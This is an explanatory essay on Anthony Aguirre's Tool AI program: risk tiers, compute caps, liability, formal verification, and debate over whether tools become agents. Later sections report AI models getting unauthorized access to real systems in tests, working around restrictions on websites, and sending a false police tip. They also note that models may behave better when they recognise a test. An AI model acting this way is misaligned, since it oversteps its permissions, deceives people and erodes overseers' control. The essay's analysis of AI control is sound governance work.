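# Tool AI as the alternative to AGI in Anthony Aguirre's "Keep the Future Human"

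## What does Aguirre mean by Tool AI?

Tool AI is the physicist Anthony Aguirre's name for artificial intelligence that people use and control, as opposed to AI that competes with them or replaces them. The central recommendation of his March 2025 essay, *Keep the Future Human*, is that humanity should develop powerful tools instead of building artificial general intelligence (AGI). Aguirre holds a chair in the physics of information at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and is co-founder and executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. He wrote the essay in his own name and describes the institute's official position as separate but compatible.

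Aguirre posted the first version of *Keep the Future Human* in November 2023 and has reworked it heavily since. In an intermediate version, *Close the Gates* (2024), he already claimed that people could get nearly all the benefits they want from AI with systems "inside the Gates", meaning below a fixed limit. He set that limit mostly by computation, with one cap on the total used to train a neural network and another on the speed at which it runs. In the 2025 rewrite he added a way of sorting AI systems by kind, and the name Tool AI for the kinds worth having. He also changed his description of the systems he judged probably manageable from "in-Gate systems" to "in-Gate tool-based systems".

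The program assumes that nobody builds AGI, which Aguirre expects to disrupt society faster than institutions can respond and to push great powers toward war. He thinks people would lose control of it, either by gradually handing over decisions or because the systems seized power. He also expects AGI to design successors until they reach superintelligence, which would far exceed the combined ability of human experts and which nobody could control. Four measures would close the Gates: compulsory accounting of the computation that AI systems use, hard caps on that computation, strict legal liability for the developers of the most dangerous systems, and safety standards that rise with risk.

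### Three properties

Aguirre sorts AI systems by autonomy (independence of action), generality (the breadth of tasks a system can take on) and intelligence (competence at those tasks). He suggests reading AGI as "autonomous general intelligence", because the systems that worry him are strong in all three. He calls this combination the triple intersection, and in early 2025 he thought only humans had it.

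People keep a role if an AI system lacks autonomy, generality or intelligence. An intelligent, general system without autonomy does nothing until someone asks it a question, and a person then has to act on the answer. If a system acts on its own but can do only one job, people still do the others. Generality matters more than it may seem to because, as Aguirre put it in 2024, "a tool that can do everything leaves little relevance for the tool-wielder".

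Aguirre's examples start with nearly harmless systems. A bot that bids in auctions acts on its own but is neither general nor especially capable. A small language model can chat about anything, though not very well, and takes no action. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, is superhuman at one board game and easy to control. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is also superhuman at one task and easy to control, but is far more useful to science. Self-driving cars are autonomous and narrow. Passive "oracles" are smart and general but only answer questions. Aguirre expects people to get enormous use out of them.

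Systems strong in two properties are more useful and more dangerous, and he warns that managing them will take major effort. Being a tool does not make a system safe. Aguirre compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger: both can maim, but the chainsaw's danger depends on how someone handles it, while the tiger's comes with the animal. (The law already holds keepers of wild animals strictly liable for harm, which he finds amusing and fitting, since he wants the same rule for systems in the triple intersection.)

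Aguirre concedes in a note that the boundary between Tool AI and AGI is not clean. Greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to increase the other two, and it may be difficult to build an extremely capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. As possible remedies, he mentions deliberately training models to be poor at planning and building oracles that avoid questions about what to do.

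### The risk tiers

Aguirre turns the properties into rules using a scale of five risk tiers, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) had introduced a month earlier. A regulator counts how many of the three properties are strong in a system. The examples include GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023; o3, a later OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers; and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns board and video games without knowing the rules in advance.

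| Property | A system is strong if it… | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | performs many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight | self-driving cars, robots, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | covers a wide scope, including tasks nobody trained it for, and learns new ones well | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars, image generators |
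| Intelligence | matches human experts at the tasks it does best (for a general system, across a broad range) | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

The count then determines what the authorities require of a developer. The essay and the institute's page have the same requirements before training but different ones before release. The essay relies on safety cases, which are documented arguments, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The institute ultimately relies on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a specified property.

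| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release, in the essay | Before release, on the institute's page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | strong in none | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | strong in one | nothing | possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use | safety audits by national authorities, with deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave |
| 2 | strong in two | registration with a national authority | a safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits | official approval of an assessment that puts a number on the risk of major harm |
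| 3 | strong in all three | official approval of a safety and security plan | a safety case that guarantees the bound, plus a permanent kill switch, alignment with human values and other specifications | formal verification of controllability, a permanent kill switch and other specifications |
| 4 | above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | a ban, until countries agree to lift the cap | the same ban | the same ban |

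Counting how many of the three properties a system has is a crude way to classify it. MuZero, a program that plays games, passes the tests for generality and intelligence, so it is in tier 2 with o3. A self-driving car that drives as well as a skilled human would presumably be in tier 2 too. Aguirre also allows that some narrow systems deserve more scrutiny than their count implies, such as an expert virology model that takes no actions.

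The institute defines a system as strongly autonomous if it can perform long tasks without much oversight. Aguirre also includes systems that "can easily be made to" do so. Similarly, a developer who claimed lighter liability because a system was "passive" would have to show that it could do very little by itself even after modest modification. A model that only answers questions in a chat window therefore does not count as passive if a programmer can wrap some software round it and turn it into an agent, a system that takes actions itself over many steps.

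Tier 4 depends on size alone. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the training cap of 10^27 FLOP was more than had been used to train any system in existence when Aguirre wrote. It is ten times the limit he gave as an example in 2024. He raised the running cap much further, from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second. By his 2024 estimate, a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to handle text as fast as a person does, so the newer cap would allow at least ten thousand such models to run at once at human speed. By his conversion, that cap equals about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. He offers both caps as starting points that governments could adjust.

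### Three definitions

Aguirre and the Future of Life Institute define Tool AI in three ways that do not cover the same systems. In the essay's table of terms, Tool AI is a combination of human-competitive general AI, narrow AI and guaranteed control. In *Engineering the future*, chapter 9 of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre starts from the diagram of the three properties and describes "a controllable tool for human use, rather than an uncontrollable rival or replacement", which in practice means AI outside the triple intersection. The institute's page does not use the diagram and defines Tool AI only by control, as any AI that people can control "with an assurance level commensurate with its Risk Tier".

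The definition in the table of terms is very demanding for general-purpose products. Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a numerical probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe the number, and commercial language models come with neither. Read literally, the definition also excludes AlphaFold because it has no generality, though he plainly doesn't intend that. The definition works better as a description of what he would like engineers to build than as a test for classifying existing systems.

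In chapter 9, whether a system counts as a tool depends on its capability. A system with two strong properties can be a tool even though it is dangerous and takes major effort to manage. A product can also stop being a tool once its underlying model becomes good enough at long tasks, even if its owner uses it exactly as before.

The institute's page defines Tool AI by assurance, so an AGI can also be Tool AI. An AGI with a mathematical proof that it is controllable and would never resist being turned off would meet the tier 3 requirement and qualify, whereas AlphaFold without an audit would not. This definition conflicts with the slogan of tools instead of AGI, but it may be closer to what Aguirre wants. He writes in chapter 9 that the Gate must remain closed to full AGI, yet his tier table allows a tier 3 system with a strong enough safety case, and elsewhere he leaves open that people may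 one day choose to build a controllable AGI. The difference between the two definitions has little practical effect while nobody can supply the proof, but if somebody could, one definition would count that AGI as Tool AI and the other would not.

### From AlphaFold to the agents of 2026

AlphaFold is easy to classify. The institute puts it in tier 1 because it predicts protein structures better than any human but has no other skills and takes no actions.

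The institute puts o3 in tier 2, as a general system that can answer doctoral-level science questions but does not act by itself. Aguirre's account makes that placement less certain, because OpenAI had already used a version of o3 to build Deep Research, an assistant that carries out many-step research on the internet, and he cites Deep Research as a strong move toward autonomous agents. In his view, the general models of that time stayed tool-like partly by design but largely because nobody could trust them with complex actions. Errors compound, so a 20-step task succeeds only about half the time if each step is 97 percent reliable. He did not expect this unreliability to last, and he gave a 90 percent chance that combinations of existing techniques would produce human-level agency.

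By late 2026 the shortfall was gone. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists leading results in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. The model scored 98 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard math problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. This range of abilities passes the test for generality, and the scores pass the test for intelligence. Operating a computer and a browser through a long piece of work comes close to meeting the autonomy test. GPT-6 Astra is therefore a tier 3 system.

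Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 belongs in the same category. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They also report that, in a controlled test, GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, autonomously hacked six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. This suggests that the triple intersection already extends beyond the most expensive products.

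Astra and Fable meet the threshold for tier 3 because they perform at expert level across a broad range of tasks. It is debatable whether they meet Aguirre's separate definition of full AGI, which is a system that autonomously performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above expert level and learns efficiently. Someone could appeal to that definition to keep calling these systems tools, but the threshold for tier 3 is lower.

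The same systems look much less alarming when measured by computation. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public records of AI training, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, or half the cap. Epoch also finds that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it doubles roughly every five months, so the largest runs should have passed the 10^27 cap by now. The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that they have, with the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, at about 1.3×10^27 FLOP.

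The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is indirect. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch researcher Josh You estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, but he seems to have meant an older generation of chips, so comparing the two numbers is not very informative.

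Anthropic's figures suggest the opposite. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong, the company has disclosed that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including the later stages of training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026 and does not rule out higher totals for Mythos and Fable.

Aguirre's accounting could give higher totals than these. He counts every computation that could have affected a model's output, including data preparation and, when a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output, the training of the larger one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* covers only the final training run. GPT-5 was the newer flagship, so a newer flagship does not necessarily use more compute in that run.

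Probably a few models have exceeded the computation cap and most of the leading ones have not. Models can now advance the state of the art with a tenth of the permitted computation, and at that size they might qualify for the lighter liability Aguirre proposes for small systems. He foresaw this problem and wrote that better algorithms might force governments to lower the cap or make computation largely irrelevant as a measure.

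Today's leading products are not Tool AI under any of the three definitions. They combine all three properties, which rules them out under chapter 9. Their developers have not supplied the guarantee in the table of terms, let alone the mathematical proof that the institute would require at tier 3. AlphaFold and other narrow systems still qualify under chapter 9, as do weaker general models that cannot act alone for long. In March 2025 Aguirre could tell many companies to continue with what they were building, because people were still closely involved in what most AI systems did. The same rules would now require the leading companies to rebuild or withdraw products already on the market, and Aguirre warned that a deployed system is "exceedingly difficult to roll back".

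## Would powerful tools stay under human control?

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre answers "a clear...maybe". He would allow quite general and powerful systems on two conditions. People must be centrally involved in what a system does and must make the key decisions. Where a system acts on its own, its developer must guarantee limits on what it can do, by stating a probability of failure and justifying that estimate.

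### People make the key decisions

Chatbots were easy to keep under human control, but agents are harder. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *AI* (2025), Aguirre described autonomy and control as "almost antithetical", since an autonomous system can keep acting without the human input that control depends on. Someone who controls a system can see what it is doing and why, redirect it, stop it in time and turn it off.

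Aguirre imagined running a thousand times faster than his boss, who asked him to invent a fusion reactor. He would have questions, such as whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100, and an hour's wait for each reply would feel like six weeks. He would probably settle most of them himself, even if he wanted to be a good employee. A system that has to keep waiting for instructions runs at human speed, which makes it easier to control but also gives customers a reason to remove the person from the process.

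The number of actions is also a problem. If AI systems took a billion actions a day and a reviewer spent ten seconds on each, one reviewer could check 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, and checking them all would take about 350,000 reviewers. In practice people can approve only a small share, so someone has to choose which decisions are key. Aguirre offers no test for this, and an AI system that made the choice would already be making a key decision itself.

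Lawmakers face a similar difficulty. The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, and a California proposal would require human approval before AI acts in critical infrastructure. An article in the JOLT Digest, an online publication of Harvard's law and technology journal, objects that such laws do nothing to ensure that the overseers are capable of the job.

### A number and a reason to believe it

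At a billion actions a day, even a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures a day. Reducing that to about one failure a year would require a rate of one in 365 billion.

The hard part of claiming a very low failure rate is justifying it, and the obvious way would be testing. By a standard rule in statistics, if a system gets through *n* independent trials without failing, one can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. Showing a rate below one in 365 billion takes about 1.1 trillion, or three years of the system's entire traffic. The trials also have to resemble real use, which they don't if attackers later look for weak spots or if the model behaves better because it recognizes a test.

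Other industries do justify very low risk estimates. The Future of Life Institute uses nuclear power as its model and writes that US regulators approve a plant only if a study estimates the yearly risk of a meltdown at below one in a million. (The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's usual benchmark for core damage is looser, at one in 10,000 per reactor per year, but regulators do ask for this kind of calculation.) Engineers can make such an estimate without a million years of operating data by combining the failure rates of a reactor's parts. If a pump fails once in every thousand times it is needed, and an independent backup fails equally often, both fail together once in a million times.

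That calculation works only for parts that mostly fail independently and in ways engineers understand. A large neural network has no such parts, and a second copy of the same model is a poor backup because it has the same weaknesses.

### Composite systems

Aguirre therefore suggests building capable systems out of limited components. Several AI models and pieces of ordinary software would work together in ways people can monitor. Some components might be black boxes, but none would come close to AGI, and only the whole system would be both general and highly capable. The components would communicate in a form people can understand, even where a less intelligible form would be more efficient.

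A hospital could plan treatments this way. One model would summarize a patient's records, another would propose treatments, and a third, from a different company, would look for mistakes. Ordinary software would check the doses against fixed limits. A doctor would then choose a treatment. The doctor could inspect what passed between the components, and no component could treat the patient by itself.

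The idea comes partly from the engineer Eric Drexler, who set out Comprehensive AI Services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler argued that many services, each doing a bounded task, could together provide general intelligence, including the ability to develop new services, without the need for a single agent with its own goals. Aguirre's other source is the Open Agency Architecture, which the researcher David Dalrymple proposed in 2022. Under this proposal, people and AI systems build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and people state which outcomes they will accept. AI then searches for a plan and must prove that the plan meets those requirements within the model.

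Aguirre concedes that composite systems might take more engineering than one enormous network. He thinks limits on computation would help by making composite systems the more practical design as well as the transparent one. But some skills may depend on broader abilities. In the *Clearer Thinking* interview, he said it would probably be hard to build a program that writes poetry without giving it general language ability, whereas AlphaFold seems to benefit from being narrow.

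Today's agents are composites in a loose sense, since they combine a language model with search, other software and sometimes more models. However, the model at the center is already very general and capable, which Aguirre wanted to avoid. The human role is also easy to remove. If the hospital replaced the doctor's approval with a script that always accepted the top proposal, the system would become an agent.

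### Formal verification

Formal verification proves that a program has a desired property for every input of a stated kind, not just the inputs somebody tested. An engineer states the property exactly, such as "a person can always shut this program down", describes mathematically how the program runs, and derives the property from that description. A separate program, the proof checker, then checks every step.

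People can accept proofs from an AI system they don't trust, because a proof is easy to check even when it was extremely hard to find. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and the model will have to try again.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro build on this asymmetry in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They suggest letting a neural network learn a skill and then using AI to translate what the network learned into ordinary code. People would verify the code and run it instead of the network. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues describe a system with a world model, which represents how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the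 AI meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. That limit would be Aguirre's number, supported by the certificate.

When Aguirre wrote the essay, formal verification worked for quite short programs and simple properties, and he expected AI to extend it to much more complex ones. That forecast has held up well. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude, working largely by itself, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long.

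In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the same ability to software. Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) contrasts this with the years experts used to spend on verification. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify.

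The proven properties are still modest. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs concern whether compiled test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, and hold within a mathematical model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system.

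None of these proofs is about Claude itself. A neural network is also a program, and someone could prove that it never crashes, but crashing isn't what worries Aguirre. A memory error can be defined exactly, as a program using memory it shouldn't, but nobody has an exact definition of "resists being turned off" in terms of the billions of numbers that make up a language model.

The other obstacle to such proofs is the size of the networks. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, did prove properties of neural networks that advise drones how to avoid collisions. One property limited a network's output whenever the other aircraft was far away and much slower. Each of those networks had 300 artificial neurons and took in five measurements, whereas a leading language model has millions of neurons and accepts text about anything. Aguirre seems aware of this gap, because he hopes for proofs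 about a general intelligence only if someone builds it by "totally different methods".

For now, it is more realistic to prove things about a wrapper, the ordinary code between a network and the outside world. The network can only request an action, which the wrapper then carries out or blocks. Engineers could prove that no payment above $100 goes through without a person's approval, whatever the network does. Aguirre also proposes chips that run a model only while an outside "governor" keeps renewing permission, so withholding the renewal turns the model off.

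But an agent that made fifty payments of $99 would still comply with the proven limit on payments. A wrapper also depends on its designers' assumptions about the world outside. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A proof that assumed an isolated network could have been valid and still not have prevented the access.

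### Do tools turn into agents?

The main objection to Aguirre's program predates it. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" as a safer alternative to the self-directed systems that worried the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organization. His example was Google Maps, which shows the user a good route but leaves the driving to them. An agent would work out the best action and also carry it out.

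Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that a driver can easily judge a route, but a person might not see what is wrong with a plan from a far more capable system. To summarize the plan helpfully, the system would need to know which of the plan's many consequences people care about, and giving a system that knowledge is much of the problem that tool AI was meant to avoid.

The writer Gwern Branwen added an argument about competition in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Gwern argued that agents are more useful because they don't wait for a human to approve each step, and that they become more intelligent because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computation. On this view, a company that insists on tools ends up with a slower, less capable product.

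Aguirre concedes much of this, since he accepts that the three properties tend to rise together, and both of his suggested remedies have drawbacks. The first is a "myopic" model, one that is poor at planning. Developers might produce one by rewarding it only for its next step, so that it never learned to prepare for later ones, but it would then be bad at the long projects that customers want to hand over. The second is an oracle that refuses to say what to do. A programmer could often get round this by asking which command a skilled engineer would type next, running that command and asking again. An oracle that refused those questions too would be much less help to engineers.

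*The future of AI is already written*, a 2025 essay by Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, makes a commercial case against building only tools. A post on the Cosmos Institute's blog lists the essay's four claims: people discover technologies rather than choose them, people do not control the direction of technology, full automation is inevitable, and full automation is desirable. If AI that replaces workers outcompetes AI that assists them, a company that builds only tools will lose. The Cosmos post replies that societies have steered technology before and calls for an AI equivalent of renewable energy.

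The industry has moved as Gwern expected, and companies informally named 2025 "the year of the agent". Anthropic's report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes some of the results. Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

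These incidents are good evidence for Aguirre's second condition, because they show that a restriction does little if an agent can find a way round it. They are much weaker evidence that agents will cause a catastrophe. The shift to agents also doesn't establish Mechanize's view that full automation is inevitable, because it happened in a market with few rules against it. Aguirre agrees that companies will build agents if left alone. In the *Clearer Thinking* interview, he said that the cost of computation pushes companies somewhat toward smaller and more specialized models, but that market forces would not be enough.

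### Making autonomy expensive

Aguirre answers the objection by proposing to change the incentives through liability. Under ordinary fault-based law, a victim usually must prove that a company was negligent. For systems in the triple intersection, he wants strict liability, under which the company pays for the harm even if it was careful. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover full damages from any responsible company, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties for the worst cases.

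Suppose an agent would earn a company $100 million a year more than a tool, but has a 1 percent chance each year of doing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If victims could prove negligence only one time in ten, the company would expect to pay $20 million a year and would build the agent. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay the full $200 million and would build the tool instead.

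A developer could return to ordinary liability through a "safe harbor", and any one of these would be enough:

- The system is weak, meaning roughly below expert level at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and quite limited set of tasks.
- It is passive, even after modest modification.
- It is small, using at most a tenth of the computation that the caps allow.
- Its developer can guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable.

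For most of these safe harbors, an agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve the developer's safety case. For the small-system harbor, credible estimates of computation would be enough. Developers of leading agents that are small enough to qualify and run within the limit on speed could therefore avoid strict liability without making the agents less autonomous. To prevent this, regulators would have to lower the threshold or drop the small-system harbor.

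Liability also works poorly when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. Aguirre accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks, and he wants judges to be able to halt dangerous projects until regulation takes over. But liability could be put in place quickly, since legislators could clarify it before anyone had written detailed technical standards.

Other proposals divide responsibility differently. The European think tank interface would shift it to developers as an agent's autonomy rises and its user loses control. The proposal follows the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car is autonomous enough. An article in Lawfare argues that users who understand the risks should sometimes be accountable instead, because society may benefit when developers release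 useful but imperfect agents. Aguirre would probably consider it a success if liability deterred developers from releasing some of those agents.

The Future of Life Institute returned to the subject in May 2026 with *A Better Path for AI*, a series of essays by Aguirre. Its newsletter from that month, *Pope Leo XIV on AI*, describes the series as a case for tools that augment people, based on *Keep the Future Human* and a later Pro-Human AI Declaration. The notes to the institute's podcast interview *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* mention liability, limits on access and guardrails outside the AI system. The launch announcement, which the blog Donline (2026) reposted, promises an "autonomy-responsibility framework" that would give companies market incentives to prefer controllable tools to autonomous agents. This framework sounds like the 2025 liability proposal under a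 new name.

### Control without the Gates

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI without caps on computation or a ban on AGI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is what people allow it to affect. For example, a very capable system can't empty a bank account it has no access to. They would rely on established methods such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the permissions it needs. They think companies have a commercial reason to use these methods, since poorly controlled products are bad for business. They also expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI.

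Aguirre could accept nearly all of these methods, but he disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether the methods will keep working as systems become much faster and more capable than their supervisors. They think people can limit what a system may do without matching its speed, much as a bank limits what a trader may lose. Aguirre thinks the system will eventually find ways around the limits faster than people can notice.

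The incidents of 2026 offer some support for each side. After discovering the unintended actions, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations although no law required it to, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to behave. But the Philadelphia police heard about the false tip only two months later, and the agent that sent it was running one of Anthropic's smaller models.

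## Could tools deliver the scientific, medical and economic benefits promised from AGI?

Aguirre thinks "we may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of AGI. The Future of Life Institute goes slightly further and writes that tools for specific problems can reliably capture almost all the benefits that AGI's developers cite. But Aguirre admits that some cures will come later.

### Existing models and narrow systems

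Aguirre's starting point is that people have barely begun to use existing AI. In a note to *Keep the Future Human*, he quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that if companies never trained anything bigger than GPT-4 and its rivals, those models would still be "enough to power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth".

Webb expects AI to spread slowly, which is part of the reason growth could last so long. In *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss* (Rodriguez, Moore and colleagues, 2023), he compares AI with earlier technologies. By his account, electricity and computing each took about 30 years to reach 50 percent adoption. Automatic telephone exchanges existed by 1892, but the number of human operators in America didn't peak until 1920, and the last ones worked until about 1980. New equipment was expensive, and at a rural exchange it might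 save only one salary. Webb expects doctors' and lawyers' associations, regulators and cautious managers to slow AI's adoption in similar ways.

Webb's 20 to 30 years is an informed guess, and it assumes a different limit from Aguirre's. Webb imagined freezing the size of models but allowing any amount of further work on them, so developers could have spent those decades turning them into agents, which Aguirre's rules would restrict. Aguirre would, however, allow larger models than Webb. His cap is fifty times the compute used to train GPT-4, which was about 2×10^25 FLOP by a common estimate.

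Slow adoption would also limit what AGI could add, which helps Aguirre's case. Webb thinks 30 percent annual growth is unlikely to last, because people would still have to adopt each new invention. If he is wrong, the loss from forgoing AGI could be enormous. An economy growing 30 percent a year expands nearly fourteenfold in a decade, while one growing 3 percent a year expands by about a third. McDowell (2026) describes a similar range in the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones's scenarios, from steady growth, with AI as one more general-purpose technology, to endless abundance. Aguirre's claim that we would lose "surprisingly little" is much easier to believe in the steady-growth scenario.

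Aguirre also points out that many of the most capable systems are narrow, including those that recognize speech, generate images or make scientific predictions. AlphaFold used about one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, millions of times below his proposed cap on computation. Scientists can direct such systems themselves. Aguirre writes that nuclear physics doesn't need an AI nuclear physicist because the world already has nuclear physicists, and that medical researchers want powerful tools and will use them.

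For jobs that need some breadth, Aguirre suggests that a developer could use half its computation for general training and half for a narrow range of tasks. This would produce a specialist that is superhuman at those tasks and has near-human general intelligence. The idea was reasonable in early 2025, but it would now need a cap much lower than the present one. Half the present cap is more computation than most leading models now use in total, so the general training alone could produce a system that a programmer could easily turn into an expert agent.

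One of the institute's weaker examples is its claim that Tool AI can save "millions of lives per year on roads". The World Health Organization puts road deaths at about 1.2 million a year, so even preventing all of them wouldn't save millions. Driving is also an awkward example of a narrow task. Aguirre notes that fairly small AI systems can drive with fair reliability, but that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for such dangerous work. Since the car already acts on its own, that knowledge moves it toward the triple intersection of autonomy, generality and intelligence.

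The institute also lists breakthroughs in pandemic prevention, without saying what they would be. A narrow program could search sewage samples for unusual genetic sequences, but stopping an outbreak also requires factories, health workers and governments willing to act. Much better evidence supports the institute's third example, cancer diagnosis.

### A country of geniuses

Aguirre writes that people don't need "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses", apparently referring to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person and carries out tasks lasting weeks by itself. He predicts that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years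 with such a system.

Amodei stresses that he means a virtual biologist that chooses experiments, directs laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods, not just a tool for analyzing data. He thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries made perhaps once a year, often techniques for measuring or altering cells. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that more talent would produce such discoveries at least ten times faster.

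Aguirre replies that millions of people already have genius that AI can help bring out. These people would match Dario Amodei's imagined "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in number but not in speed.

How much AGI's extra speed would help depends on what slows research down. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, three for thinking and seven for experiments and trials. Tools that halve the thinking time would deliver it in eight and a half years. An AGI that thought instantly would deliver it in seven, only a year and a half sooner. Amodei would answer that a "country of geniuses" could also pursue many more drugs at once and shorten the seven years by designing better experiments.

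The Future of Life Institute took up this dispute in March 2026, when it released Javorsky (2026), *AI vs Cancer*. Emilia Javorsky is a physician and scientist who directs the institute's Futures Program. According to the institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, she argues that the complexity of biology, poor data and misaligned incentives hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does. She sees realistic uses for AI in developing drugs, running trials and cutting medical bureaucracy. In *F Cancer*, the AI critic Gary Marcus agrees with much of the essay, though not all of it, and particularly praises its attack on technosolutionism.

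Amodei names several of the same obstacles, including the time cells take to grow and the scarcity of good data, and he doubts that even powerful AI could fit a century of progress into one year. He and Javorsky disagree about whether intelligence can find ways around these obstacles within a decade. If Javorsky is right, the world loses less by forgoing AGI, but tools won't cure cancer quickly either.

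### Mammograms and hurricanes

The best medical evidence for narrow tools comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared AI-supported screening with the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious findings for them, according to Lund University.

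With AI support, radiologists caught 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 percent without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The radiologists using AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and they had less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial measured the accuracy of screening, not deaths, so it does not show how many lives the software saves.

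*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* identifies the software as Transpara, a convolutional neural network, a common design for recognizing images. It is well inside the Gates, Aguirre's proposed limits on AI, because it has high intelligence at one task, has no generality, and leaves the decision to a radiologist. A different system had more mixed results in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. It detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, but it would also have recalled 6.5 percent of women for further tests instead of 5.5 percent.

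Google DeepMind's hurricane model is another tier 1 system, and human forecasters still issue the warnings. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, which gives people an extra day to prepare. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), Michael Lowry compared it with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the season up to September 6. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30 percent at five days, and their strength about as well.

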